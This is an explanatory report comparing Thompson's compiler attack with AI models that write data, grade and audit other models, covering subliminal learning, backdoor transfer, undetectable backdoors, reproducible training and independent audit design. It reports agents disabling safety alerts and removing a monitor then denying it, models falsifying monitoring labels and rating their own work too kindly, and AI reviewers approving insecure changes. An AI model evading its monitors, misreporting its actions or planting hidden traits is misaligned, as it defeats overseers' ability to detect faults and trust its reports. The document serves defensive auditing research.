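A compromised compiler can interfere with its own inspection because it builds the disassembler and debugger that an investigator would use. AI models now play a similar role in building other AI models. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that models write and filter training data, label preferences and judge outputs, all of which people used to do. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were using language models to interpret the inner workings of other models and monitor their written reasoning before coding agents became popular in late 2025. Anthropic has also built agents that audit new models by designing tests and running open-ended investigations.

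### What corresponds to what

| With compilers | With AI models | How good the comparison is |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training programs, and any written account of how the model should behave | People can read these, but they don't settle what the model will do |
| Compiler | The training process, including any models that write data or grade answers | It has no exact standard of correct output |
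| Executable | The weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves | Nobody can yet read them as a program |
| Parent compiler | Earlier models that wrote data, grades or code for the new one | A model can have several parents, each responsible for part of it |
| Reviewer | People and models that read the data, write the tests and monitor the result | The reviewing model may be a close relative of the one under review |
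| Disassembler | Tools and models that interpret the weights | They give an interpretation, where a disassembler gives exact instructions |

The notation c(S, E) for compilers needs one more term here. For a model, write

```
W2 = t(W0, D, R)
```

where W0 is the set of starting weights, D the training data and grades, and R the random numbers that training uses. An earlier model W1 can influence W2 through D. It can also be the starting point W0, or have written some of the code that carries out t.

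Several writers have compared AI systems that write code to compilers. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, argues that language models that write code "present an even more opaque security challenge than classical compilers", because an analyst can find a backdoor's instructions in an executable but not in a model's weights. This difference has grown now that AI agents can read machine code well. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, write that "Today's 'compilers' increasingly include AI coding agents", some of which produce new versions of themselves.

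The post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* accepts much of the comparison but disputes one part of it. A compiler can corrupt the disassembler, but the post argues that, for the foreseeable future, an advanced AI system "will not be able to employ an analogous attack that hides its weights". This is right about the weights file, since an auditor can copy it to an unrelated machine and see the true numbers, as an investigator can with a suspect compiler. But she can learn very little from the numbers alone, and an AI system may have helped to make the tools she uses to interpret them.

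An attacker can also use Thompson's attack directly against AI. Light Blue Touchpaper's *ML models must also think about trusting trust* describes a compiler that detects whether a model processes images or text and inserts a suitable backdoor while preparing the model to run. Reading the training data would not reveal the backdoor. Reproducible builds and DDC apply to this attack unchanged, because the compiler is ordinary software.

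### Where the comparison fails

Source code determines what a correctly compiled program will do, but nothing determines a model's behaviour so precisely. Two models trained on the same data with different random numbers may answer a question differently without any error in training. An auditor therefore can't define a corrupted model as one that departs from its source, and must instead decide which behaviour counts as a fault and look for it.

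Unlike Thompson's backdoor, which someone had to write, a fault in a model can arise without anyone intending it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat rewarded behaviour, "incentivizes not pointing out issues in your own work". A model trained this way might review its own code poorly, and possibly other models' code too. Compilers also pass on accidental faults, as tcc did with its sign-extension bug, but that bug did not make debuggers hide it. A model's tendency not to report problems directly weakens any audit it carries out.

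### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Researchers have studied training data more closely than any other channel. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this work. In the best-known experiment, a "teacher" model is instructed to love owls and then continues lists of numbers. The experimenters discard every answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists without the instruction. The student acquires the teacher's preference for owls.

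The preference passed between models derived from the same base model (the general model from which developers make specialised versions), but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The signal also depends on exact patterns in the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain why the starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student both start from W0, and that L measures the teacher's error on some task of its own. Training moves the teacher a small distance e in the direction u, the one that reduces L fastest. The student then takes one step towards matching the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. Let J be the table showing how those outputs respond to a small change in each weight, and Jᵀ the same table with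 rows and columns exchanged. Then, to a close approximation:

```
teacher's weights:              W0 + e·u
gap between the outputs:        e·J·u
student's first step:           s = k·Jᵀ·(e·J·u)        k is a positive step size
agreement of s with u:          u·s = k·e·|J·u|²        never negative
```

Because u is the direction in which L falls fastest, a small step with a positive component along u also lowers L. The student gets slightly better at the teacher's task without seeing an example of it. This does not happen when J·u is zero, meaning the teacher's change has no effect on the unrelated outputs.

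*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that J is the same for both models because they begin with identical weights. With different starting weights, the student has a different table, and the proof doesn't rule out a step that points away from u. The theorem also covers only one small step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that it doesn't guarantee agreement later in training. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the student may recover a smaller part of the change when the teacher has moved far from the shared start.

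### How robust the effect is

In June 2026 two groups offered different accounts of subliminal learning. One, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), traced it to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Instructing the teacher model to love an animal shifts its activity in that direction, and training the student on numbers the teacher wrote shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. Removing the shift while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Models represent concepts differently, which would explain why a trait rarely passes from one base model to another.

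Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect came from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that saves computing power by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on the text before the question. One student model had been trained with an opening line that called it ChatGPT. With that line in place, 97.9% of its answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, compared with 13.0% with no opening line. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. An auditor who used a different opening line from the trainers could therefore have missed a very strong trait.

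Feng and colleagues overturned the claim about LoRA in November. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which the earlier comparison had not done. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest LoRA adapter named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights on 500,000 different lists also passed on the preference strongly, but repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect.

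This makes it harder to test a dataset by training a model on it. The same data may have almost no effect in the auditor's test but a strong effect in the developer's much larger run. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of AI-written data account for the intended training method.

Their experiments also qualify the rule about shared base models, because number-based preferences did transfer between different base models, though weakly. A related effect, phantom transfer, crosses between models more readily. In phantom transfer, a teacher model answers ordinary questions while instructed to favour, say, the United Kingdom. Experimenters remove every answer that mentions the country, and a model that knows the target removes answers with subtler signs of favour. A model trained on the remaining answers still picks up the preference. Later investigations found faint traces of the preference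 that people and models could often identify by reading the data. Using a different base model therefore protects well against patterns specific to one model, but less well against a bias that survives in the meaning of the text.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

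### From owls to backdoors

A fondness for owls is a simple, harmless trait, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more complicated traits can pass the same way. They trained a teacher to answer in French when a question contained a female name and in English otherwise. In compiler-attack terms, the name is the trigger and the French is the payload. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the experimenters kept the lists most characteristic of the teacher, about 90,000 in all. The lists contained no names or French.

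On average, three students trained on these lists answered in French 23.5% of the time when a question had a female name, and never otherwise. They also answered in French for female names that were not in the teacher's training data. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number as well as the numbers themselves, which is an unusual amount of help. Another student, which received only the numbers, needed 4.5 million lists. Its rate peaked at 17.0% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end.

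Dubiński and colleagues also used an internal adjustment to make a teacher cheat in a chess game that it could win only by cheating. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers without the adjustment cheated no more than the original model. The cheating result matters more for safety than the French one. However, the researchers describe all their settings as somewhat artificial and don't claim to have shown that such transfer matters in commercial training.

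One of these transfers did not occur when the student was built on a different base model. A teacher had extra training in counting letters, and training a related student on its answers to unrelated questions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student built on Nemotron scored 9.5% after training on such a teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on an ordinary model's.

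Thompson's backdoor reproduced itself exactly, but the French backdoor lost most of its strength in one generation, from 95.5% in the teachers to 23.5% in the students. If every later generation kept the same fraction, the rate would fall as follows:

```
95.5%  →  23.5%  →  5.8%  →  1.4%
```

Nobody knows whether the fraction would stay the same, but a fault that fades like this would need something else to sustain it, such as a reward during training.

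### Bias through selection and grading

A model can influence its successor even if it writes none of the training text. Feng and colleagues tested a method called logit-linear selection, which uses an existing collection of questions with a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b. For each question q, the method calculates how much a hidden instruction h would strengthen the model's preference for a:

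```
w = [log P(a | q, h) − log P(b | q, h)] − [log P(a | q) − log P(b | q)]
```

P(a | q, h) is the probability that the model assigns to answer a given question q and instruction h. The experimenters set h to "You really love owls", kept the pairs with the highest w, and trained a student to favour a over b. In many set-ups, the student began to favour owls. A reviewer who checked each pair separately would find an ordinary question and two ordinary answers, because the bias comes from which pairs are in the set.

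The experimenters selected the pairs for this purpose, using a formula that a model grading answers in the normal way would not apply. The experiment therefore shows that selection can carry a bias, but not how much bias ordinary grading carries. There is some reason to expect errors in ordinary grading too, because Transformer reports a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were.

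### Code that an agent writes for its successor

Code is the channel most like the one in Thompson's compiler attack. Roesner and Kohno report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now writes a substantial part of its own later versions, though people review the changes. The same kind of agent can write the programs that train a model, run its tests and record its scores. A mistake in the testing or scoring programs could make a bad model look good without changing the model.

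Roesner and Kohno tested whether a fault could persist in agents that improve themselves. They used three experimental systems in which the underlying model stays fixed while the agent rewrites its own tools and instructions to score better on practice tasks. An attacker who could tamper only with the practice tasks could sometimes make later versions write insecure code for unrelated work. In the successful main runs, all 30 sampled solutions to ordinary tasks contained the weakness.

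More practice on clean tasks did not remove the fault. After several further rounds, 28 to 30 of every 30 solutions were still insecure, and using a general security benchmark did little better. Only tasks designed with knowledge of the fault had much effect, removing it from one system and reducing it in the other two.

AI reviewers did not prevent the problem either. One system submits every proposed change to three model reviewers, each with different instructions. In some runs, all three endorsed the harmful change because it raised the score. In another run, the agent called the change a "security anti-pattern", but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the change stayed. When Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer whose only task was to veto insecure changes, it approved the first one and objected to the next. The reviewers and the agent shared a cause of error, since both gave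 weight to the same misleading score.

The attack persisted as Thompson's did, but it was less reliable and easier to detect. It failed with some models, and it worked on one of the three systems only after the researchers changed that system's internal instructions. The source code of Thompson's compiler showed no trace of the attack, but these agents carried the harmful advice in readable instructions or tools, where a person or an ordinary security scanner could have found it.

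### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents interfered with systems meant to catch their misbehaviour (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, The Korea Times, 2026). On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and may have thought this instruction covered the alerts. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

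OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and couldn't yet tell whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both cases arose in internal coding work and that the company did not consider them its most severe incidents.

Under either explanation, an auditor can't treat a monitor that an agent can edit, or the agent's own account of what it did, as an independent check on that agent. These cases are much simpler than a compiler that corrupts a disassembler, because a missing monitor leaves a gap that another system can detect, while a corrupted disassembler keeps working and shows false results. There is also no sign that the agents arranged for later models to do the same.

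### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an auditor can't always avoid these channels by testing the finished model thoroughly with her own tools.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, this is infeasible even with a computer fast enough to try every password as short as Thompson's.

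An auditor with access to the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures. But for certain learning methods based on random features, the same paper describes a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone who has the model's weights, design and training data. The attacker runs the prescribed training program on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, R in the notation above. Anyone checking a model by repeating its training therefore has to know where those numbers came from.

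The paper concludes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is true in the sense that no test can catch every possible backdoor, but many actual backdoors are much easier to find. The proof that a backdoor can be hidden even from an auditor with full access covers particular learning methods, not the training of large language models. It also concerns backdoors that a skilled attacker designed to be undetectable, so it has little bearing on faults that arise by accident.

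### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) responded to the earlier result by showing that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their methods use random self-reducibility, the property that the answer to a particular question can be computed from the answers to random ones.

A simple example shows the idea. Suppose that the correct rule is to multiply a number by 7 and keep the remainder after dividing by 101. A backdoored model follows this rule except when the input is 40. The user knows only that the rule is a multiplication of this kind, which means that the answer for x + r, minus the answer for r, is the answer for x. To find the answer for 40, she picks a random number, say 23, and asks about two others:

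```
model's answer for 40 + 23 = 63:     37
model's answer for 23:               60
37 − 60 = −23, which is 78 after adding 101
correct answer for 40:               7 × 40 = 280, remainder 78
```

The model receives the input 40 only if the random choice produces it. If the model is wrong on a fraction d of all inputs, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most 2d, whichever input the attacker chose as the trigger. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the risk further.

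Renaming variables before a DDC test is a similar defence. The mathematical version gives a guarantee and doesn't require access to the model's weights or code. But it depends on the correct answers having a suitable structure, as they do for multiplication. Nobody has shown that this holds for the questions an AI auditor has to answer, such as "Is this program safe?"

### How much of Thompson's loop exists in AI

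| Part of the loop | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One version helps to build the next | Claude Code writes much of its successors' code | Ordinary practice |
| The system under inspection weakens the inspection | OpenAI's agents disabled alerts and a monitor | Happened in real work, for unknown reasons |
| Innocent-looking material carries a trait to another model | Subliminal learning | Small experiments with planted traits, mostly within one base model |
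| A trigger and its payload pass the same way | French answers to female names | Small experiments, with partial transfer |
| A fault survives repeated rebuilding from clean material | Roesner and Kohno's self-improving agents | Staged, and in readable instructions instead of weights |
| Full access to the finished product does not reveal the fault | Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' second construction | Proved for some learning methods, not for large language models |
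| A model makes the tool that interprets it conceal its fault | No public demonstration | Not shown |
| One hidden fault copies itself into both successors and auditors | No public demonstration | Not shown |

Thompson's attack was dangerous because one small piece of code did all of these things at once. Different AI systems have done different parts of this, and experimenters often supplied the fault, chose the data or changed the instructions. Taken together, the results don't show that a single model has done all of these things.

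An audit can fail even without the complete loop. Suppose a company builds its auditing model from the same base as the model under audit and trains both on data from one earlier model. Subliminal learning is strongest under these conditions, so both models could acquire the same trait, and the auditor might then treat it as normal. This could happen without any mechanism designed to detect the auditor or copy the fault into it. Even if no trait were transferred, the two models could make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data.

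## Repeating an AI training run and comparing the result

Outsiders can check a reproducible executable by building it again and comparing the bytes. The equivalent for AI would be to repeat a model's training and compare the weights. In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) argues that auditors have no alternative for very large models, because nobody can audit one by reading it. In the notation W2 = t(W0, D, R), repeating the run requires the starting weights (W0), the data and grades (D), the random numbers (R), and the programs and machines that carry out t. Hatta proposes that developers record these down to the version of each software library, the model of each chip and the layout of the network connecting the chips.

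The hardware belongs on the list because two runs with the same data, programs and random seed usually produce different weights if the machines differ.

### Why one recipe gives different weights

A computer stores a fractional number to a limited number of digits, so it rounds after nearly every operation. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three numbers:

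```
(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20  =  0
0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20)  =  0.1
```

In the first line the 0.1 disappears, because 10^20 + 0.1 has 22 digits and the computer keeps about 16.

Training consists largely of computing long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) divide each sum among many small units and combine the partial results. How they divide it depends on the GPU's design, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the batch size (the number of examples they handle at once).

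The resulting differences start small, but each training step builds on the one before. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU. They used the same software and random seed and turned on the software's settings for repeatable results, yet the weights drifted further apart as training went on. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, trained a model with eight billion weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, using each maker's standard routines. Both runs used a 4-bit number format, which makes rounding matter more. The two models' errors on the training text differed from the first step onward. Over 200 steps on web text, the median difference was 0.75% and the largest was 13%.

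### Getting the same answer twice

A finished model has the same problem when people use it. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The lab had set the model to always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), which should have made every answer the same. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

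The lab traced the differences between answers to batch size. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the batch size changes how the GPU divides its sums, so an answer depends on how busy the server is. Engineers had often blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel units finish. The lab rewrote the routines to add in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the new routines and 26 without them.

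Repeatable answers matter for checking training because models write much of the training data. If a teacher model's answers vary with server load, nobody can regenerate the data it wrote. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that when a model reasons at length, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning. However, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports identical results from repeated runs when the GPU model, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs stayed the same.

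### Checking a run in pieces

Most proposals for checking training avoid a full repeat. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a way for developers to show that they had done the work of training a model. The developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals. A checker starts from one checkpoint, re-runs the training up to the next, and compares her result with the saved one. Because of the rounding differences she can't expect an exact match, so she allows a tolerance. If V is her result and W(i−1) and W(i) are the two checkpoints, a common measure is

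```
           distance from V to W(i)
error  =  ---------------------------------------------------------------
           average of the distances from W(i−1) to V and from W(i−1) to W(i)
```

The tolerance gives a dishonest developer room to cheat, and later researchers forged training histories that passed the check. For example, a forger can pick "random" starting weights that are already close to the final ones, or construct training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction.

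Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, block both tricks by calculating the random seed from a hash of the training data. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing a single example changes both. This also limits the attack in which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues hid a backdoor in the random numbers, because the developer can no longer choose those numbers individually. The developer may still add a short number of its own to the calculation, so it could train several times with different numbers and keep the model it prefers.

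Their other test uses the fact that a model does unusually well on text it has just seen and then gradually forgets it. Each checkpoint should therefore show signs of the data that the developer says came just before. Checking this on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the training itself, not counting any re-running. In experiments with a small language model, the test detected when a developer had secretly skipped data. It can't detect added data, because the checker doesn't know what to look for. Re-running a segment where data was added can reveal it, but a developer who adds a modest amount to a few segments may escape detection. Choi and colleagues therefore say that their method can't yet detect an inserted backdoor. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data during training.

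Srivastava and colleagues got rid of the tolerance. The developer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they keep, then round, which removes most differences caused by hardware. Results can still differ when a value falls near a rounding boundary. One GPU may get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds them the same way. The weights then matched exactly on all three types of GPU. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The larger of the two models had only 117 million weights.

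Disputes are also easy to settle when training can be repeated exactly. If the final weights differ, the two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints, halving the range each time until they find the first one that differs. Even with 80,000 checkpoints this takes about 17 comparisons, and a judge then has to repeat only the short stretch of training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

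### The state of the art in 2026

The largest complete run that outsiders can check bit for bit appears to be Gensyn's Open-1B. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (*OPEN-1B*, 2026) trained this model, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. Their software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every supported machine. Where machines behave differently, it makes them all match the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps does the same everywhere. Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every hundredth step and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published hash.

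This method slowed training, which took 27.8 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, roughly five times as long as optimised software would have needed. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained on a tenth as much text as the developers of OLMo 2 1B, a comparable model, and Open-1B has a lower average score.

Rhyner and colleagues have a method that takes less computation, so far tested only on short runs. If a computer adds numbers exactly and rounds only at the end, the order of addition doesn't affect the answer. This is normally slow, but 4-bit numbers have so few digits that a GPU's ordinary arithmetic often adds them exactly. CertiSum identifies the sums for which this is certain and calculates the others by a slower, exact method. After 200 training steps, an eight-billion-weight model was identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. It also stayed identical when the number and arrangement of AMD GPUs changed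 during a run. With larger inputs, exact addition made each step 12% to 61% slower.

Some commercial developers already make training repeatable for their own use, mainly to find bugs. *DASH* (2026) describes the practice as increasingly standard in industry, although it can slow one important routine by up to 37.9%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports repeatable routines for every stage of training and use, with "minimal performance overhead". This could let DeepSeek's engineers repeat their work exactly, but outsiders would also need the training data.

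What outsiders can repeat depends on what a developer publishes. The examples below come from Donaghy and colleagues.

| What outsiders get | Examples | What they can repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model through the company's service | GPT, Claude, Gemini | None of the training |
| The weights | Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek | The model's answers, but not its training |
| The weights, data and recipe | OLMo, Apertus, Marin, Pythia | The training, with a similar but not identical result |
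| All of these, with reproducible arithmetic and a hash for each step | Open-1B | Any step, bit for bit |

Only the developer of a closed frontier model, or an auditor it trusts with its data and weights, could try to repeat the model's training. Open-1B also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Commercial models usually go through reinforcement learning afterwards. Hatta says that the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, have made that stage repeatable too.

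### A full repeat or a spot check

Repeating the whole of Open-1B's training would take about 32,000 GPU-hours on the original equipment. Few organisations could afford this for a frontier model, and Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Checking a random sample of steps costs far less. If a developer altered a fraction f of the steps and an auditor replays n of them, she misses the alteration with probability of about (1 − f)^n. For 300 of Open-1B's steps, less than 0.4% of the run:

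```
1% of the steps altered:     0.99^300         ≈  5% chance of missing it
one step altered:            1 − 300/80,957   ≈  99.6% chance of missing it
```

Spot checks are therefore good at catching a developer who misreports much of the training, but poor at catching a backdoor, which may need only a few examples. Gensyn's answer is to have many volunteers each certify different steps until they have covered the whole run.

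These volunteers have the same weakness as rebuilders who all install the same compiler, because both the training and the audit rely on RepOps, which is proprietary.

### Why DDC does not carry over

Replaying a run corresponds to the regeneration check in DDC, which both clean and corrupted compilers can pass. Suppose a teacher model with a hidden trait wrote some of the training data. An auditor who replays the training on that data gets the same weights, including whatever the student picked up from the teacher. If she has the teacher write the data again using repeatable routines, she gets the same data. The obvious next step would be to replace the teacher with an unrelated model, as DDC replaces the parent compiler, and compare the results.

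That comparison fails because nothing fixes what a sound teacher should write. Stage1 and an honest parent must turn s_A into the same bytes, because their shared source determines the output. But if two honest models, T1 and T2, receive the instruction "write ten addition problems for children", one may begin with 3 + 4 and the other with a story about apples. Both have done the job properly. Write D1 and D2 for their data:

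```
compilers:   c(s_A, stage1)  =  c(s_A, c_P)         if both compilers are sound
models:      t(W0, D1, R)    ≠  t(W0, D2, R)        even if both teachers are sound
```

A compiler that hasn't been tampered with should pass the equality test, but a teacher model would almost never pass even without a hidden trait, so a mismatch is not evidence that the teacher has one.

Allowing a tolerance doesn't fix the comparison, because one wide enough to accept any two honest teachers would also accept many dishonest ones. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing only the order of the training data moved the weights much further than changing the GPU did, and entirely different text would probably move them further still. Further rounds can help with compilers but not here, because two student models that then teach others will again generate different data.

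DDC still applies to the ordinary software beneath training, including the compilers that build the training programs, if the auditor can get the source. Exact arithmetic extends the idea a little further. If every sum has only one right answer, two teams could write separate training libraries to the same specification, and both would have to produce the same weights from the same data. This would address the weakness in Gensyn's audit. The matching results from AMD and NVIDIA GPUs partly check the two makers' chips and compilers in the same way, though a fault in CertiSum's own source could have affected both runs.

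### What a matching run proves

If every step matches and the auditor can trust the software she used, she knows that the stated recipe produced these weights. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that this does not remove a model's biases, but they go too far in saying that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". She can be certain which documents the developer used, but the published collection contains 332 million of them, and reading one every minute, day and night, would take more than 600 years.

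AI agents could read the training data faster, but through subliminal learning, data can pass on a trait that no reader would notice. When earlier models have written part of the data, the auditor also needs to know which models they were and how their developers trained them. Hatta proposes that systems able to improve themselves keep a signed log of every checkpoint, every change to their training code and every dataset they generate. The auditor could use this log to trace a fault to its source, but she would have to detect the fault some other way.

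## Setting up an AI audit that does not rest on the audited system

To find a fault, an auditor has to study the model itself. She asks it questions, gives it work to do and examines its internal activity. People can't do all of this by hand for a frontier model, so other AI models write many of the test questions, grade the answers and summarise the results. No equivalent of DDC can show her that these helpers lack the fault she is looking for. She can still arrange the audit so that a single fault is unlikely to affect every part of it, which takes six steps:

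| Step | Main choice | Main cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the models involved | How far back to go | Staff time, especially if nobody kept records | Nobody can say where part of the audit came from |
| Choose auditors with separate ancestry | A rival's model, an older model or people | Showing an unreleased model to outsiders, or using a weaker auditor | The auditor and the audited model give the same wrong answers |
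| Test the auditors on planted faults | Which faults to plant, and how well to hide them | Training faulty models, with new faults for each round | Missed faults, or alarms about sound models |
| Give them access | Anything from a written report to the weights and training data | Security risks and weeks of work | The conclusions depend on evidence the auditors couldn't see or publish |
| Compare their findings | Voting, averaging or following up every alarm | Time spent on false alarms | A serious finding never reaches the final summary |
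| Keep some checks free of AI | Reading by hand, simple programs or older tools | Slow work that covers little | These checks find something that the AI auditors passed |

### Tracing the models involved

Existing models help with most stages of developing a new one, and sometimes with the documentation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

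For each tool, dataset and grader, the auditor should therefore record which models wrote it, which models run it and which could have changed it. Suppose that a company is auditing a new model, M5, with help from its previous model, M4. Part of the record might look like this:

| Part of the audit | Models involved | What the auditor does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | M4 wrote them and staff edited them | Adds questions written by people or an unrelated model |
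| Grader | M4 | Regrades a sample by hand |
| Program that averages the scores | A coding agent running on M5 wrote it | Replaces it |
| Tool that describes M5's internal activity | M4 wrote its training examples | Tries it on a model with a known fault |
| Summary of the results | M4 | Reads the records behind it |

The averaging program is the most urgent problem, because M5 could have affected its own score. The other entries are a risk if M4 and M5 share a fault, which is plausible if M4 also wrote some of M5's training data.

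The record should also include labels on data, because Anthropic reported in case studies published in July 2026 that frontier models had falsified labels meant for AI monitoring. The record should be kept where no agent can edit it, because OpenAI's agents have switched off alerts and removed a monitor.

Tracing takes little effort if developers keep records as they go, but it is slow if someone has to reconstruct the history from old logs. It will never be complete, because developers train models on text from the web, some of which other models generated. If the auditor can't trace part of the audit, she should mark its history "unknown" and treat that part as possibly related to the model.

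### Choosing auditors with separate ancestry

Subliminal learning is strongest between models with the same base, so the auditing model should have a different base, and preferably a different developer. But models from different companies may still share ancestry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from the company Writer both failed on about 22% of the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

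That pair was extreme, but most models shared errors to some degree. On Helm, a public set of test results covering 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

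An auditor can measure this before she chooses a model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that allows for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

Suppose that two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, and that they give the same answer to 80% of the questions. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%:

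```
chance agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3  ≈  0.653
similarity       = (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653)  ≈  0.42
```

A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge, without an answer key, whether other models' answers to hard questions were right. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The preference remained when the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy.

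Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. This weakens the case for seeking independence by using several of the best models. However, they say they can't establish that similarity causes the biased judgements, only that the two are correlated. Both studies also used models that are now old, and their fixed-option questions are much simpler than an audit.

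Newer evidence also suggests that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested also often failed on the same inputs.

Each possible substitute has drawbacks. A rival's model is likely to share fewer ancestors with the audited model, but using it may mean giving a competitor's system access to unreleased work. An older model may be safer but less capable. People share fewer causes of error with a model than another model does, though the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment also made some of the same mistakes as one another. An auditor who can make only one substitution should replace the helper whose work is hardest to check, which is often the grader.

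### Testing auditors on planted faults

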